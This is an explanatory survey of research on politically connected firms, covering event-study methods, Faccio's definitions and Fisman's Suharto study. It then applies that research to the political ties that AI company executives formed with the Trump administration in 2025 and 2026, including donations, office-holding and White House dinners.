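# Research on politically connected firms and AI executives' ties to government

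## What counts as a political connection, and how common connections are

Research on politically connected firms is a field of economics and finance that studies what happens to a company when its owners or top executives have ties to people in office. Such a tie, called a political connection, may come through public office itself, family, friendship, money or past employment. The central questions are whether a company gains when its head is close to a president, and how anyone could tell. The second is harder to answer because a company that wins a government contract after its founder dines with the president might have won it anyway, and presidents tend to invite people who build large companies. Economists have worked on ways around this problem since the 1990s, with much of the early evidence coming from Indonesia, Malaysia and the US Senate. The same questions now arise about the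 heads of the large American AI companies.

### Why a tie may or may not pay

A political connection doesn't always benefit a company, because politicians want something in return. Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, model this as a bargain between a politician and a company's manager. They wrote mainly to explain why state-owned companies are so inefficient, but they also meant the model to cover private companies under political influence. The politician wants the company to hire L more workers than it needs, each at a wage w. These workers produce nothing useful to the company, but they may belong to a union whose support the politician wants. To persuade the manager to hire them, the politician can arrange a transfer t from the treasury to the company. In a fully private company, the shareholders bear the whole extra wage bill, so the deal changes profit by t − wL,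 less any bribe the manager pays.

If a politician offers a company a $10 million subsidy to hire 100 unneeded workers at $60,000 each, the company comes out $4 million ahead. If it has to hire 200, it loses $2 million. A manager who is free to refuse would turn down the second deal, but Shleifer and Vishny also consider politicians who control hiring themselves, through ownership or regulation, and can overrule the manager. The finance ministry and taxpayers may object to subsidies, which limits how much the politician can offer.

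A favor is a government decision that benefits a firm and that officials would not have made, or not on the same terms, without the firm's political connection. A rent is income that a firm earns from privilege or protection rather than from making better or cheaper products. *Politically connected firms* (Faccio 2002) recounts an Indonesian example of both. Timor, the car company of President Suharto's son Tommy, was exempt from duties on parts from Korea, so it could undersell its competitors by thousands of dollars per vehicle. The exemption was the favor, and whatever Timor earned because of it was rent.

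There is some direct evidence that companies keep or add jobs in return for such treatment. In *The Costs of Political Influence* (2011), Desai and Olofsgård found that influential firms in developing countries enjoy privileges but face restrictions on firing workers. In *The Cost of Political Connections* (2018), Marianne Bertrand and three co-authors found that connected companies add jobs in politically contested areas in election years and are less profitable.

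### Reading a gain from share prices

If a tie is worth money after all such costs, investors should pay more for the company's shares when they learn of it. An event study is a method that infers the value of something from how share prices move when unexpected news about it arrives. It starts from the abnormal return (AR), the part of a share's price change that the movement of the wider market does not explain:

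AR = R − (a + b × market return)

R is the share's actual return on a given day. The researcher estimates a and b by fitting a line to the share's daily returns against the market's over an earlier, uneventful period. The slope b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. The bracket is therefore the return expected from the market's movement alone. Since news can leak early and investors can be slow to react, researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days around the event to get the cumulative abnormal return.

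Suppose that a is 0.05%, b is 1.2, and the main owner of a company unexpectedly joins the cabinet on day 0:

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.50% | +0.65% | +0.75% | +0.10% |
| 0 | −1.00% | −1.15% | +0.85% | +2.00% |
| +1 | +0.25% | +0.35% | +0.25% | −0.10% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 2.00%. The share rose by less than 1% on the day of the news, when it would ordinarily have fallen by more than 1%. If the company was worth $50 billion, investors valued the appointment at about $1 billion. That figure is net of whatever they expected the company to give in return, so the method is a fair test of the bargain that Shleifer and Vishny described.

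The best-known early application is Raymond Fisman's 2001 study of rumors about Suharto's health. In a larger study, *Sudden Deaths* (2007), Faccio and Parsley found that when 122 politicians died suddenly, the 8,191 companies based in their home towns lost 1.7% of their value on average.

### Faccio's definition and count

Measuring how common political connections are requires a definition that works in countries as different as Zimbabwe and Italy. The usual point of reference is *Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio 2006), the published successor to the 2002 draft. Under its definition, a company is connected if one of its large shareholders or top officers sits in parliament, is a minister or head of state, or has a close relationship with a top politician or party. A large shareholder is anyone who controls at least 10 percent of the votes, and a top officer is the chief executive, president,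 vice-president or secretary.

Some cases are clear-cut. BP was connected because its chief executive, Lord Browne, sat in the House of Lords. Giovanni Agnelli was a senator for life, so the 18 listed Italian companies in which his family controlled more than 10 percent of the votes counted as connected. Four more were connected because Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi was their largest shareholder.

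Faccio acknowledged that close relationships are a looser category. It includes ties to former heads of state and prime ministers, ties to foreign politicians, well-known ties to parties, and officeholders who had recently left a company, such as Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary and former chairman of the drug maker Gilead Sciences. It also includes friendships, but only those mentioned in The Economist, Forbes or Fortune. The French retail magnate François Pinault qualified because Forbes had listed his friendship with President Jacques Chirac as his "sole hobby". George W. Bush and Dick Cheney's many friendships with energy executives did not qualify because Forbes had not written about them.

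Campaign money does not count as a connection under this rule. An executive who gives millions to a president's campaign but holds no office is unconnected unless some other tie exists. This gap matters a good deal for AI executives. Faccio (2007) defends the choice in *The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms*, a companion paper on the same data, arguing that ties visible in public sources are more likely to last than donations.

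Faccio compared the names of ministers and legislators with those of the officers and shareholders of listed companies. She took ministers' names from a CIA directory and government websites, and legislators' names mostly from parliaments' own sites. The main company database often gave only a surname and initials, which is of little help in Korea, where many people share surnames such as Kim and Park. She therefore looked for full names in other sources and dropped any case she could not confirm. She counted relatives of ministers but not those of ordinary legislators, because she lacked the data. Outside Asia, she mostly missed relatives with different surnames, so her data omit the marriage between the families of the Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien and the tycoon Paul Desmarais. Faccio preferred to understate connections rather than overstate them, so her totals are best read as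 a minimum.

Vanderbilt University's press release on the 47-country data, *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (2003), reports that Faccio found 541 companies with a connection among more than 20,000. They made up almost 3 percent of listed companies but close to 8 percent of the world's stock market value, so connected firms are much larger than the average firm. Okazaki and Sawada, who study connections in Japan, note that only 35 of the 47 countries had any connected firms. Bauerle Danzman and Winecoff (2020) point out in *Public-Private Partnerships* that connected firms accounted for more than a quarter of market value in Malaysia, Russia, Thailand and the United Kingdom.

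Britain's place in that group shows why the count should not be read as a measure of favors. One life peer at the head of a company the size of BP adds the company's whole market value to the total, but Faccio observes that a single member of the British Parliament has no unusual power, because members vote along party lines. She also insists that being connected is not the same as being corrupt, and that the ties she counted were legal where they occurred.

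Faccio found that connections are more common in countries with more corruption and with barriers to foreign investment, and rarer where regulations set more limits on what officials may do. They are also more common in more transparent political systems, perhaps partly because ties are easier to find where people must disclose them. To explain the low counts in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Colombia, Faccio pointed to strict rules, for instance bans on politicians sitting on company boards. But she also mentioned in her 2002 draft that the data miss most ties to ministers and legislators of earlier governments, and that this gap is widest in Latin America, so the counts there may be too low.

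All of this describes the years around 2000. Bauerle Danzman and Winecoff repeated the analysis with 2018 data and found more connections in every place they compared except Hong Kong and Indonesia. Their results are preliminary, and they also counted private companies and all board members, so it is not yet clear how much of the increase is real.

### What happens when a new tie forms

To test whether political connections are worth anything to companies, Faccio ran an event study on announcements of new connections and found a significant rise in company value. Faccio and Parsley report that the events came from 35 countries and involved either officers and large shareholders entering politics or politicians joining company boards. Value rose only when businesspeople entered politics. It rose more when they became prime minister than when they became members of parliament, and more for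 large shareholders than for directors. The gains were also larger in highly corrupt countries.

This fits the bargaining story rather well. An owner who becomes prime minister can grant favors and keeps a stake in the company that receives them, so there is hardly anyone to bargain with. A politician who joins a board may expect something in return. Still, the null result for board appointments may not hold everywhere. *Politics and Finance*, a review of the field by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), cites work by Goldman, Rocholl and So in which share prices rose when companies appointed politically connected directors.

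Evidence from the United States supports the other half of the finding. According to *Executives in Politics*, the share of federal elected offices held by business politicians grew from 13.3 percent in 1980 to 22.6 percent in 2018, and companies earned positive abnormal returns when their executives won. Faccio and Parsley point out a limit of Faccio's own estimates, which is that investors had partly expected the events. If investors give a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning, the share price already includes 60 percent of the value before election day, and the event study measures only the rest.

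### More debt, more market share, weaker accounts

In the companion paper, Faccio compared 458 connected firms with 15,733 others, using 1997 accounts. Long-term debt made up 28.14 percent of total capital at connected firms and 24.19 percent at the others. The average connected firm had 18.04 percent of its industry's market value in its country, compared with 9.48 percent for the average unconnected firm. Both gaps were wider when the connection was through an owner rather than a director. Connected firms' taxes also looked lower, but that difference was mostly not statistically significant after she controlled for size, country and industry.

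These figures are consistent with easy credit and protection from competitors, but they do not prove either. The owner of a country's largest company may find it easier to get into politics, and Faccio's connected firms were on average three times as large as the others. She tried to test which came first by separating politicians with at least ten years in politics from newer ones, since favors should accumulate over time. The gap in market share between connected and other firms was larger for those tied to the veterans, as expected, but the gap in debt was about the same for both groups. She also checked whether connected firms employ more people relative to their assets, as they should if they return favors by hiring, and found no difference. That fits poorly with the evidence on firing and election-year hiring, though a worldwide average for one year could easily miss jobs that appear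 only in contested districts before a vote.

Return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was 5.38 percentage points lower at connected firms than at otherwise comparable ones. This is compatible with the rise in share prices, because return on equity measures how well a company is doing in a given year, while an abnormal return measures how much a piece of news changes what investors think the company is worth. A badly run company can gain a great deal from a political connection and still be badly run. Faccio suggests that weak companies may seek connections as a way out of trouble, and that politicians may be poor managers.

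Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, followed 450 politically connected firms from 35 countries and found that governments were significantly more likely to bail them out than similar unconnected firms. Among the firms that were bailed out, the connected ones performed worse financially. The prospect of a bailout is valuable to shareholders even though it adds nothing to profit in an ordinary year.

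*Businesspeople in Elected Office*, a study of 2,706 firms and regional elections in Russia, comes closer to isolating the effect of the tie itself. It uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms whose directors narrowly won with firms whose directors narrowly lost. The two groups should be much alike before the election, so the general weakness of connected firms should not distort the comparison. A win raised a firm's revenue by 60 percent and its profitability by 15 percent over a term in office, apparently through access to bureaucrats. The benefit shrank when many businesspeople won seats at once.

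Akey and colleagues conclude from some 25 years of such work that political ties are generally valuable to shareholders. They add that the definition of a connection matters. Studies of the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, which made it easier for companies to spend money on politics, disagree on whether politically active firms gained value, lost value or barely changed. Researchers have begun to study the downsides more recently, and some of these affect people other than shareholders. In Italy, for example, connections help firms survive but reduce innovation. Connected firms themselves are most at risk when power changes hands. During the Arab Spring, Egyptian companies with ties to groups competing for power lost value as protests made their group less likely to stay in charge.

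## How share prices are used to value a connection

### Rumors about Suharto's health

Fisman, in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used investors' reactions to rumors about President Suharto's health to estimate what ties to him were worth to Indonesian business groups. By the mid-1990s Suharto was in his seventies and had ruled Indonesia for almost three decades, and some of the country's largest groups depended on his goodwill. When a rumor spread that he was ill, investors in Jakarta had to consider what those groups would be worth without him.

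Comparing profits would not have worked well. Connected companies may spend much of what they gain on keeping the connection, so their profits can look ordinary even when they depend on favors. Someone who is good at winning over a president may also be good at business, so high profits are weak evidence that the connection is valuable. A rumor about the president's health avoids both problems because it changes the odds that the president will still be in office next year but leaves the company's factories, debts and managers as they were.

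To find out who depended on Suharto, Fisman used ratings from the Castle Group, a Jakarta consultancy that helped foreign companies find local partners. Its consultants had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 on how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups run by Suharto's children and by old allies such as Liem Sioe Liong scored 5, while the Bakrie brothers' companies scored 1. The 25 groups had 79 companies on the Jakarta stock exchange. Fisman subtracted 1 from each rating, so his scale, which he called POL, runs from 0 to 4.

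A search of news archives produced 484 stories, nearly all of them about six episodes between 1995 and 1997. For each episode Fisman fitted a line relating companies' share returns to their POL scores. The slope is the difference in return, in percentage points, that went with one extra point of dependence:

| Episode | Slope |
|---|---|
| January 30–February 1, 1995 | −0.58 |
| April 27, 1995 | −0.31 |
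| April 29, 1996 | −0.24 |
| July 4–9, 1996 | −0.95 |
| July 26, 1996 | −0.57 |
| April 1–3, 1997 | −0.90 |

All six slopes are negative, although only the last three are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. They differ in size because some rumors were more alarming than others. As a measure of alarm, Fisman took the return on the Jakarta index minus the return that other Asian markets would have predicted, which he called NR. The slopes followed NR very closely, with a correlation of 0.98. He therefore pooled all 455 observations into one equation:

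R = 0.06 − 0.19 × POL − 0.32 × NR + 0.28 × (NR × POL)

R is a company's return over an episode, in percent. The interaction term at the end lets the penalty for dependence grow with the seriousness of the rumor. One extra point of dependence changes the return by −0.19 + 0.28 × NR. The change is −0.47 percentage points if a rumor pushes the market down by 1 percent, and −1.03 if it pushes the market down by 3 percent.

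### From a rumor to a death

The rumors only made it more likely that Suharto would go, so they reveal only part of what the ties were worth. To estimate the rest, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta in August 1997 how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly. The most common answer was 20 percent. Putting that into the equation gives:

−0.19 + 0.28 × (−20) ≈ −5.8 per point of dependence

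−5.8 × 4 ≈ −23

The most dependent companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent ones. This figure compares the two ends of the scale, but later writers sometimes apply it more broadly. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, cite it as the share of the average firm's value that came from its tie to Suharto.

The figure is fragile in any case. In Fisman's equation, even the steepest slope of the six episodes, −0.95, corresponds to a market fall of less than 3 percent, so the bankers' 20 percent is far outside anything he observed, as he acknowledges. If they had said 10 percent, the gap would have been 12 points. The interaction term also has a standard error of 0.11, which alone allows a gap of anywhere from about 6 to 40 points. Taken literally, the equation implies that the least dependent companies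 would gain 6 percent on Suharto's death and the most dependent would lose 17 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a market fall of 20 percent. The ratings are also a weakness, since they are the opinions of a few consultants, who compiled them for a seminar in early 1996, after two of the six episodes. Still, Fisman found that returns were lower at every step up the scale, which would be unlikely if the ratings were mostly noise.

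The finding that dependent companies lost more is better supported than the 23-point figure. Fisman tested whether these companies react more strongly to bad news of any kind by looking at bad news that had little to do with Suharto's health: the week in August 1997 when Indonesia let its currency float, and trading days that followed a drop of more than 2 percent in the US market. Dependent companies did no worse than the others on those days.

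Suharto fell in May 1998, but Fisman could not use his fall to value connections. Investors had expected it, and it came amid riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue program. Suharto's successor, B. J. Habibie, was also his longtime ally. Shares in the companies of Suharto's children fell drastically in early 1998, but across the whole sample Fisman found no systematic relationship between a company's dependence on Suharto and its share returns.

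### Ties to American officials

An American official has less personal control over the economy than Suharto had, so the effects should be smaller. The largest estimate comes from the financial crisis. On the afternoon of Friday, November 21, 2008, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Geithner knew many of the heads of Wall Street firms. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for ties between him and 603 listed financial firms, using meetings in his official diary, shared seats on nonprofit boards, and headquarters in New York City. Connected firms gained about 6 percent relative to other financial firms by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12 percent after ten days. When news about Geithner's taxes put the nomination at risk in January 2009, connected firms lost value,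 but the effect was smaller and less certain.

The government bailed out Citigroup, which had more ties to Geithner than any other firm, on the Sunday after the leak. This made it harder to isolate the leak's effect, so the researchers excluded the 10% of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. The effect remained, but it then depended on 12 firms with diary meetings and 8 with personal ties. Connected firms did not gain significantly when the government bailed out Bank of America two months later, so a general hope of bailouts probably does not explain the effect.

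Acemoglu and colleagues consider corruption implausible in this case. They suggest investors expected an official to take advice from people he already knew when he had to act fast, with little oversight and hundreds of billions of dollars to distribute. If that is right, a tie is worth most when officials have wide discretion.

The evidence on Vice-President Dick Cheney fits this explanation. In *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) identified companies linked to Cheney through corporate boards. They examined share prices around his heart attacks and his surprise selection as George W. Bush's running mate, and checked whether the companies' value rose and fell with the chances of a Bush victory in 2000 and of war in Iraq. In every case they estimated the value of the ties at zero, with enough precision to make a large effect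 unlikely. They concluded that American institutions keep this kind of favoritism under control. In *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, Milyo (2012) suggests instead that a vice-president may have less to give than a Treasury secretary in a financial crisis.

Connections to presidents have mostly positive but modest effects on share prices. Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends*, used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between executives of large and mid-sized listed companies and federal officials from 2009 through 2015. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's cumulative abnormal return averaged 0.38 percent. The average was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the rest.

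A company may get a meeting because something important is already happening to it, and its shares might have risen anyway. Brown and Huang answer this objection with two findings. Shares also rose when the White House released the logs, especially if the press had not already reported the visit. In the three days after Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, shares of companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70 percent worse than those of similar companies without it. Nobody could repeat the study for Trump's first term because he closed the logs to the public in April 2017, as Financial Advisor reported.

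Companies usually choose their political ties, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a tie from whatever led the company to seek it. Trump's victory helped with this problem because many companies had dealt with him as a property developer and television personality, before he ran for president. Child, Massoud and colleagues (2021), in *Surprise election for Trump connections*, treat these as ties that became political by accident. They studied 64 large companies with such ties and found abnormal returns of up to 3.7 percent over the 21 days around the election. The same companies lost a little value in 2017 when the Justice Department appointed Robert Mueller to investigate Russian interference in the election. Child and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gains reflect corruption or just the new administration's familiarity with certain companies.

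### The party or the person

Studies that use donations are harder to interpret. Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, compared about 3,000 listed American companies after the 2024 election. Five days after the vote, companies whose chief executives gave mainly to Republicans had cumulative abnormal returns 3.5 percentage points higher than those whose chief executives gave mainly to Democrats. Koch and Schiereck take this as a sign of how much personal loyalty matters.

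Milyo's objection to earlier studies of this type also applies here. A company that expects to profit from a party's policies has good reason to support that party, and it will gain from the party's victory even if nobody in the new government knows its chief executive. Milyo points out that if the correlation between donations and share gains in the 2000 election were causal, donations to parties would have earned a return of about 2,000 percent. Investors would have to be extremely irrational to pass up such a return.

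Better data on timing do not solve this problem. In *Political Capital*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) examined a shock much like Fisman's, the attempt on Trump's life on July 13, 2024. His chance of winning in betting markets rose by 7.5 percentage points, and on the next trading day companies that gave mostly to Republicans outperformed companies that gave mostly to Democrats by 1.2 percent. Because the shock had nothing to do with any company's business, this is convincing evidence that investors expected Republican-leaning companies to do better under Trump. It doesn't show whether they expected this because of favors or because of tax cuts and deregulation that would benefit any company in the same industry.

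A better approach is to study events that move power from one person to another within the same party. When Senator Henry Jackson of Washington died in 1983, his influence over defense spending passed to Sam Nunn of Georgia, also a Democrat. Milyo recounts that share prices fell about 2 percent for companies in Washington state and rose about 1 percent for companies in Georgia, while those of companies whose only link to either senator was campaign money did not react.

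Liu and Stanfield applied the same idea to presidents. They studied 13 close early primaries from 2004 to 2016 and looked at companies whose directors had worked or served on boards with the candidates. Companies tied to the winner gained about 1 percent relative to companies tied to the same party but not to the winner. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so although they can differ on policy, they differ much less than the two parties do. This is good evidence that personal ties to a president have some value apart from policy, but the evidence that donations bring the same benefit is much weaker.

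### Technology companies in 2025

In April 2025 The New York Times, in *Tech C.E.O.s Spent Millions Courting Trump*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lost 22 percent of their combined market value since Trump's inauguration in January. The largest technology companies and their heads had donated millions to the inauguration. The Nasdaq, an index weighted heavily toward technology companies, had fallen 21 percent over the same period, largely because of Trump's tariffs, so the five companies' loss does not show that the donations were wasted. Their abnormal return was −1 percent if their shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq, and +1 percent if they normally move 1.1 times as much. The five companies also make up a large part of the Nasdaq, so this method partly compares them with themselves.

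A more basic problem is that nothing about the ties changed during those weeks. Investors already knew about the donations and the dinners, and the new information was about tariffs. The fall in share prices does not show whether the companies would have done even worse without their efforts. The later recovery in their shares is not evidence that the efforts helped, since the wider market recovered too.

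Tesla offers something closer to a real test. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been Trump's largest backer and then an official in his administration. On June 5, 2025, the two men traded insults on social media for hours, and Tesla's shares fell 14 percent, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Plunges After Trump-Musk Conflict Erupts*. Ivanova (2025), in *Tesla loses $152 billion in market cap after Musk-Trump spat*, called it the largest loss of market value in the company's history. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell by about 0.5 percent that day. Tesla's shares swing more than most, so suppose that they usually move twice as much as the market, and ignore their small average return on quiet days:

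Abnormal return = −14% − (2 × −0.5%) = −13%

That is roughly $140 billion, and hardly any of it is due to the overall market. TopAuto noted that the shares had also risen 29 percent in the week of Trump's election. They therefore rose when the tie became more valuable and fell when it broke. Acemoglu and colleagues found the same pattern for Geithner, on a much smaller scale.

Still, the $140 billion reflects more than the value of Musk's friendship with the president. In Fisman's episodes, investors feared losing a patron. Here they had to consider that the patron might become an enemy, and a company can lose more from a hostile government than it gained from a friendly one. The quarrel was also partly about a bill that would end a tax credit for electric car buyers, which JPMorgan analysts expected to cost Tesla $1.2 billion in profit for the year. Investors had known about the bill for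 weeks, but the quarrel may have changed their view of its chances of passing.

Tesla's share price after Musk broke with Trump would also reflect investors' guess about how customers would react. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, a study of vehicle registrations by county, estimates that Musk's political activities reduced Tesla's US sales by between 1 million and 1.26 million vehicles from October 2022 to April 2025. Breaking with Trump might have won back some Democrats or driven away Republicans.

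This is also one company on one day, whereas Fisman studied 79 companies over six episodes. Tesla's shares had fallen at least as far on March 10, less than three months earlier, while the alliance was intact. Some analysts thought the quarrel mattered less than Tesla's own plans. Seth Goldstein of the research firm Morningstar told ABC News that the company's upcoming tests of driverless taxis were a bigger event.

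### Companies without a share price

This method does not work for companies whose shares are not publicly traded, which in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Private companies are valued when they raise money, but months may pass between rounds, and a few investors negotiate the price in private. If a company's valuation doubles between two rounds, no one can tell how much of the increase is due to its products and how much to political contact, such as a dinner at the White House.

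Researchers could instead look at listed companies that own part of a private one, but the effect on their share prices would be hard to detect. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion holds a $100 billion stake in an AI developer, and news of a political tie raises the developer's value by 5 percent. The stake gains $5 billion, less than 0.2 percent of the owner's value and well within the range of an ordinary day's price changes.

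A stock market listing removes this obstacle only gradually. Acemoglu and colleagues used 250 trading days of returns, ending 30 days before the event, to estimate how the shares in their sample normally moved with the market. A newly listed AI developer would need to trade for more than a year before anyone could apply the same procedure to it. Even then, its first market price would already include what investors thought its existing ties were worth, so an event study could measure only the value of later changes to those ties.

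## How AI executives are tied to governments

Several heads of the largest US technology companies attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The companies whose owners or chief executives were there made up about 20 percent of the US stock market's value. Soon afterwards, the economist Simon Commander compared these technology leaders to Asia's business families in an article for 360info. He had recently written a book with Saul Estrin on the ties between politicians and large family-owned groups in Asia, and he asked whether the United States was heading the same way.

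Commander also saw large differences between the American technology companies and Asian business groups. The five most valuable technology companies had revenue equal to 6 percent of US GDP in 2024, while Samsung's revenue alone exceeds 20 percent of South Korea's. Revenue is not a share of GDP, so these figures are only a rough guide to size, but the gap is wide. The American companies also dominate particular sectors, whereas Asian groups often spread across many. Commander still thought ties to government endangered competition, and he expected any benefit to come through public contracts and light regulation.

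Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what political ties are worth to AI companies. The closest studies cover listed American companies in all industries. Koch and Schiereck studied chief executives' donations before the 2024 election. Like Child and colleagues, Schabus finds in *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth* that companies with older ties to Trump gained value around the 2016 election. Schabus also finds that losing those ties later reduced the companies' value. Advocacy groups have compiled long lists of AI executives' ties, but they tend to assume that these ties benefit the companies. Claypool (2026), for example, calls the companies and their executives self-serving in the subtitle of *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen.

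### Holding office

Elon Musk came closest to holding high office. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla investors pleaded with him to step back and focus more on the company. He said goodbye at the Oval Office on May 30, six days before he and Trump fell out in public.

Musk's companies would probably count as politically connected under Faccio's definition, even though he was not a minister, because of his close relationship with Trump, which the business press covered extensively. It is less clear when the connection ended. A researcher who coded Tesla as connected for all of 2025 would treat the months when the two men were allied the same as the months when they were quarreling.

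David Sacks is harder to classify because he is an investor who doesn't run an AI company. Trump appointed him in December 2024 to oversee policy on AI and cryptocurrency. By September 2025 he also chaired the president's council of science advisers, according to *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025). Sacks kept investments in technology companies, and the White House gave him ethics waivers, which let an official work on matters that could affect his own holdings. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy in the industry's favor. Sacks denies that he had a conflict of interest.

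Faccio's definition would not cover most of this case. A White House adviser is not a minister, and a venture capital fund can easily reach Faccio's 10 percent threshold in a young company but rarely in a large AI developer. The charge against Sacks is also broader than favoritism. If he pushed for lighter rules for everyone, the result was an industry-wide benefit, which goes to all firms in the sector, connected or not, including those he had invested in.

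In China, the definition is easy to apply but not very informative. Lei Jun, the founder and chief executive of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars and develops AI models, is a deputy in the National People's Congress. That makes Xiaomi a connected firm on the strictest reading. But the congress has almost 3,000 members and normally meets once a year, so a seat carries little power of its own. The Communist Party also has a direct presence in companies, through party organizations that Chinese law requires them to accommodate. Matching the names of legislators with those of executives would identify Lei's seat but miss these organizations, which exist in many companies whose heads hold no office.

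### Money

Most of the AI executives' known ties to Trump involve money, which Faccio leaves out. The first large round of gifts went to his 2025 inauguration. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows about $241 million in donations after refunds. Trump's first inauguration raised $107 million, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025).

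The filing from Trump's inaugural committee lists $1 million from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on December 13, 2024, and $1 million from Amazon ten days later. Anthropic gave $50,000 in January. Meta gave $1 million, as did Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. NBC News' *Major corporate interests and megadonors gave $239 million to fund Trump's inauguration* also lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Perplexity and C3.ai as donors. Altman said he was eager to support Trump's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Perplexity's chief business officer told GZERO Media that the company wanted to "be a good partner to the administration."

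These gifts came after the election, so they cannot have been meant to help Trump win it. They are therefore better evidence than ordinary campaign donations that a company wanted his goodwill. But they are little help in comparing companies, because nearly all the large ones gave. The amounts are also uncertain. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Amazon, Microsoft and General Motors had told Congress they had given more than the committee reported to the FEC.

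Altman donated in his own name, while Amazon donated as a company. A study of corporate donations would therefore count Amazon as a donor but not OpenAI, even though both gifts were the same size and went to the same committee.

The gifts to super PACs were much larger. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give directly to candidates. In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. That fall they gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives. According to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, Greg Brockman's largest previous federal donation was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton in 2016.

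Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which would be almost a quarter of what the committee raised in the second half of 2025. But Particle.news' *Tech and AI Executives Lead 2025 Mega-Donations to MAGA Inc*, which summarizes an NBC review of FEC records, reports that he and his wife gave $12.5 million each. Someone who matched FEC records with a list of company officers would find only his $12.5 million.

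In a post on X explaining the gift, Brockman praised the administration's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community," according to NBC News' *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC*. His statement is equally consistent with liking the president's AI policy and with wanting access to the president. NBC also reports that Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, gave $1 million to MAGA Inc. in December 2024 and $1 million to the inauguration. His largest previous donation was $90,000.

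MAGA Inc.'s spending is weak evidence that its donors were not mainly trying to elect particular members of Congress, since they had more direct ways to do that. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* calculates from FEC filings that the committee had raised $449 million by mid-October 2026 but reported only $44 million of outside spending in that year's House and Senate races. The Brennan Center found that 96 percent of the committee's money came from donors of $1 million or more, so few people could give enough to stand out to the president.

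Money from AI companies also goes to Trump's opponents and to candidates who want more regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 and had given more than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined Anthropic's board in May 2025 after giving more than $20 million to Democrats. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a counterweight to Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who favor lighter regulation.

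Neither group's spending fits the usual idea of a political connection very well. If Leading the Future's candidates win and loosen the rules, Anthropic benefits along with OpenAI. The spending may still bring a donor closer to the winners, however.

Political giving can also cause conflict with a company's own employees. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that in the fall of 2026 Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction." Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from employees. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so a political tie that annoys staff could cost them more than the donation itself.

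### Meetings and public praise

On September 4, 2025, Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders at the White House. Smith lists 33 people, including Trump, the first lady, White House staff and several guests' partners. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI attended, as did Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Trump, who asked him how much he would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg answered $600 billion through 2028. Altman thanked Trump for supporting OpenAI's Stargate data center project, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his policies on AI.

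Meredith O'Rourke, who ran fundraising for Trump's 2024 campaign, was also there, and the Brockmans gave their $25 million to MAGA Inc. the same month. Neither fact shows what anyone discussed. The guest list is a poor measure of who has access to the president. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was absent, but Smith notes that he tends to skip such events and prefers one-on-one meetings. Musk was absent too, and said he had been invited but could not attend.

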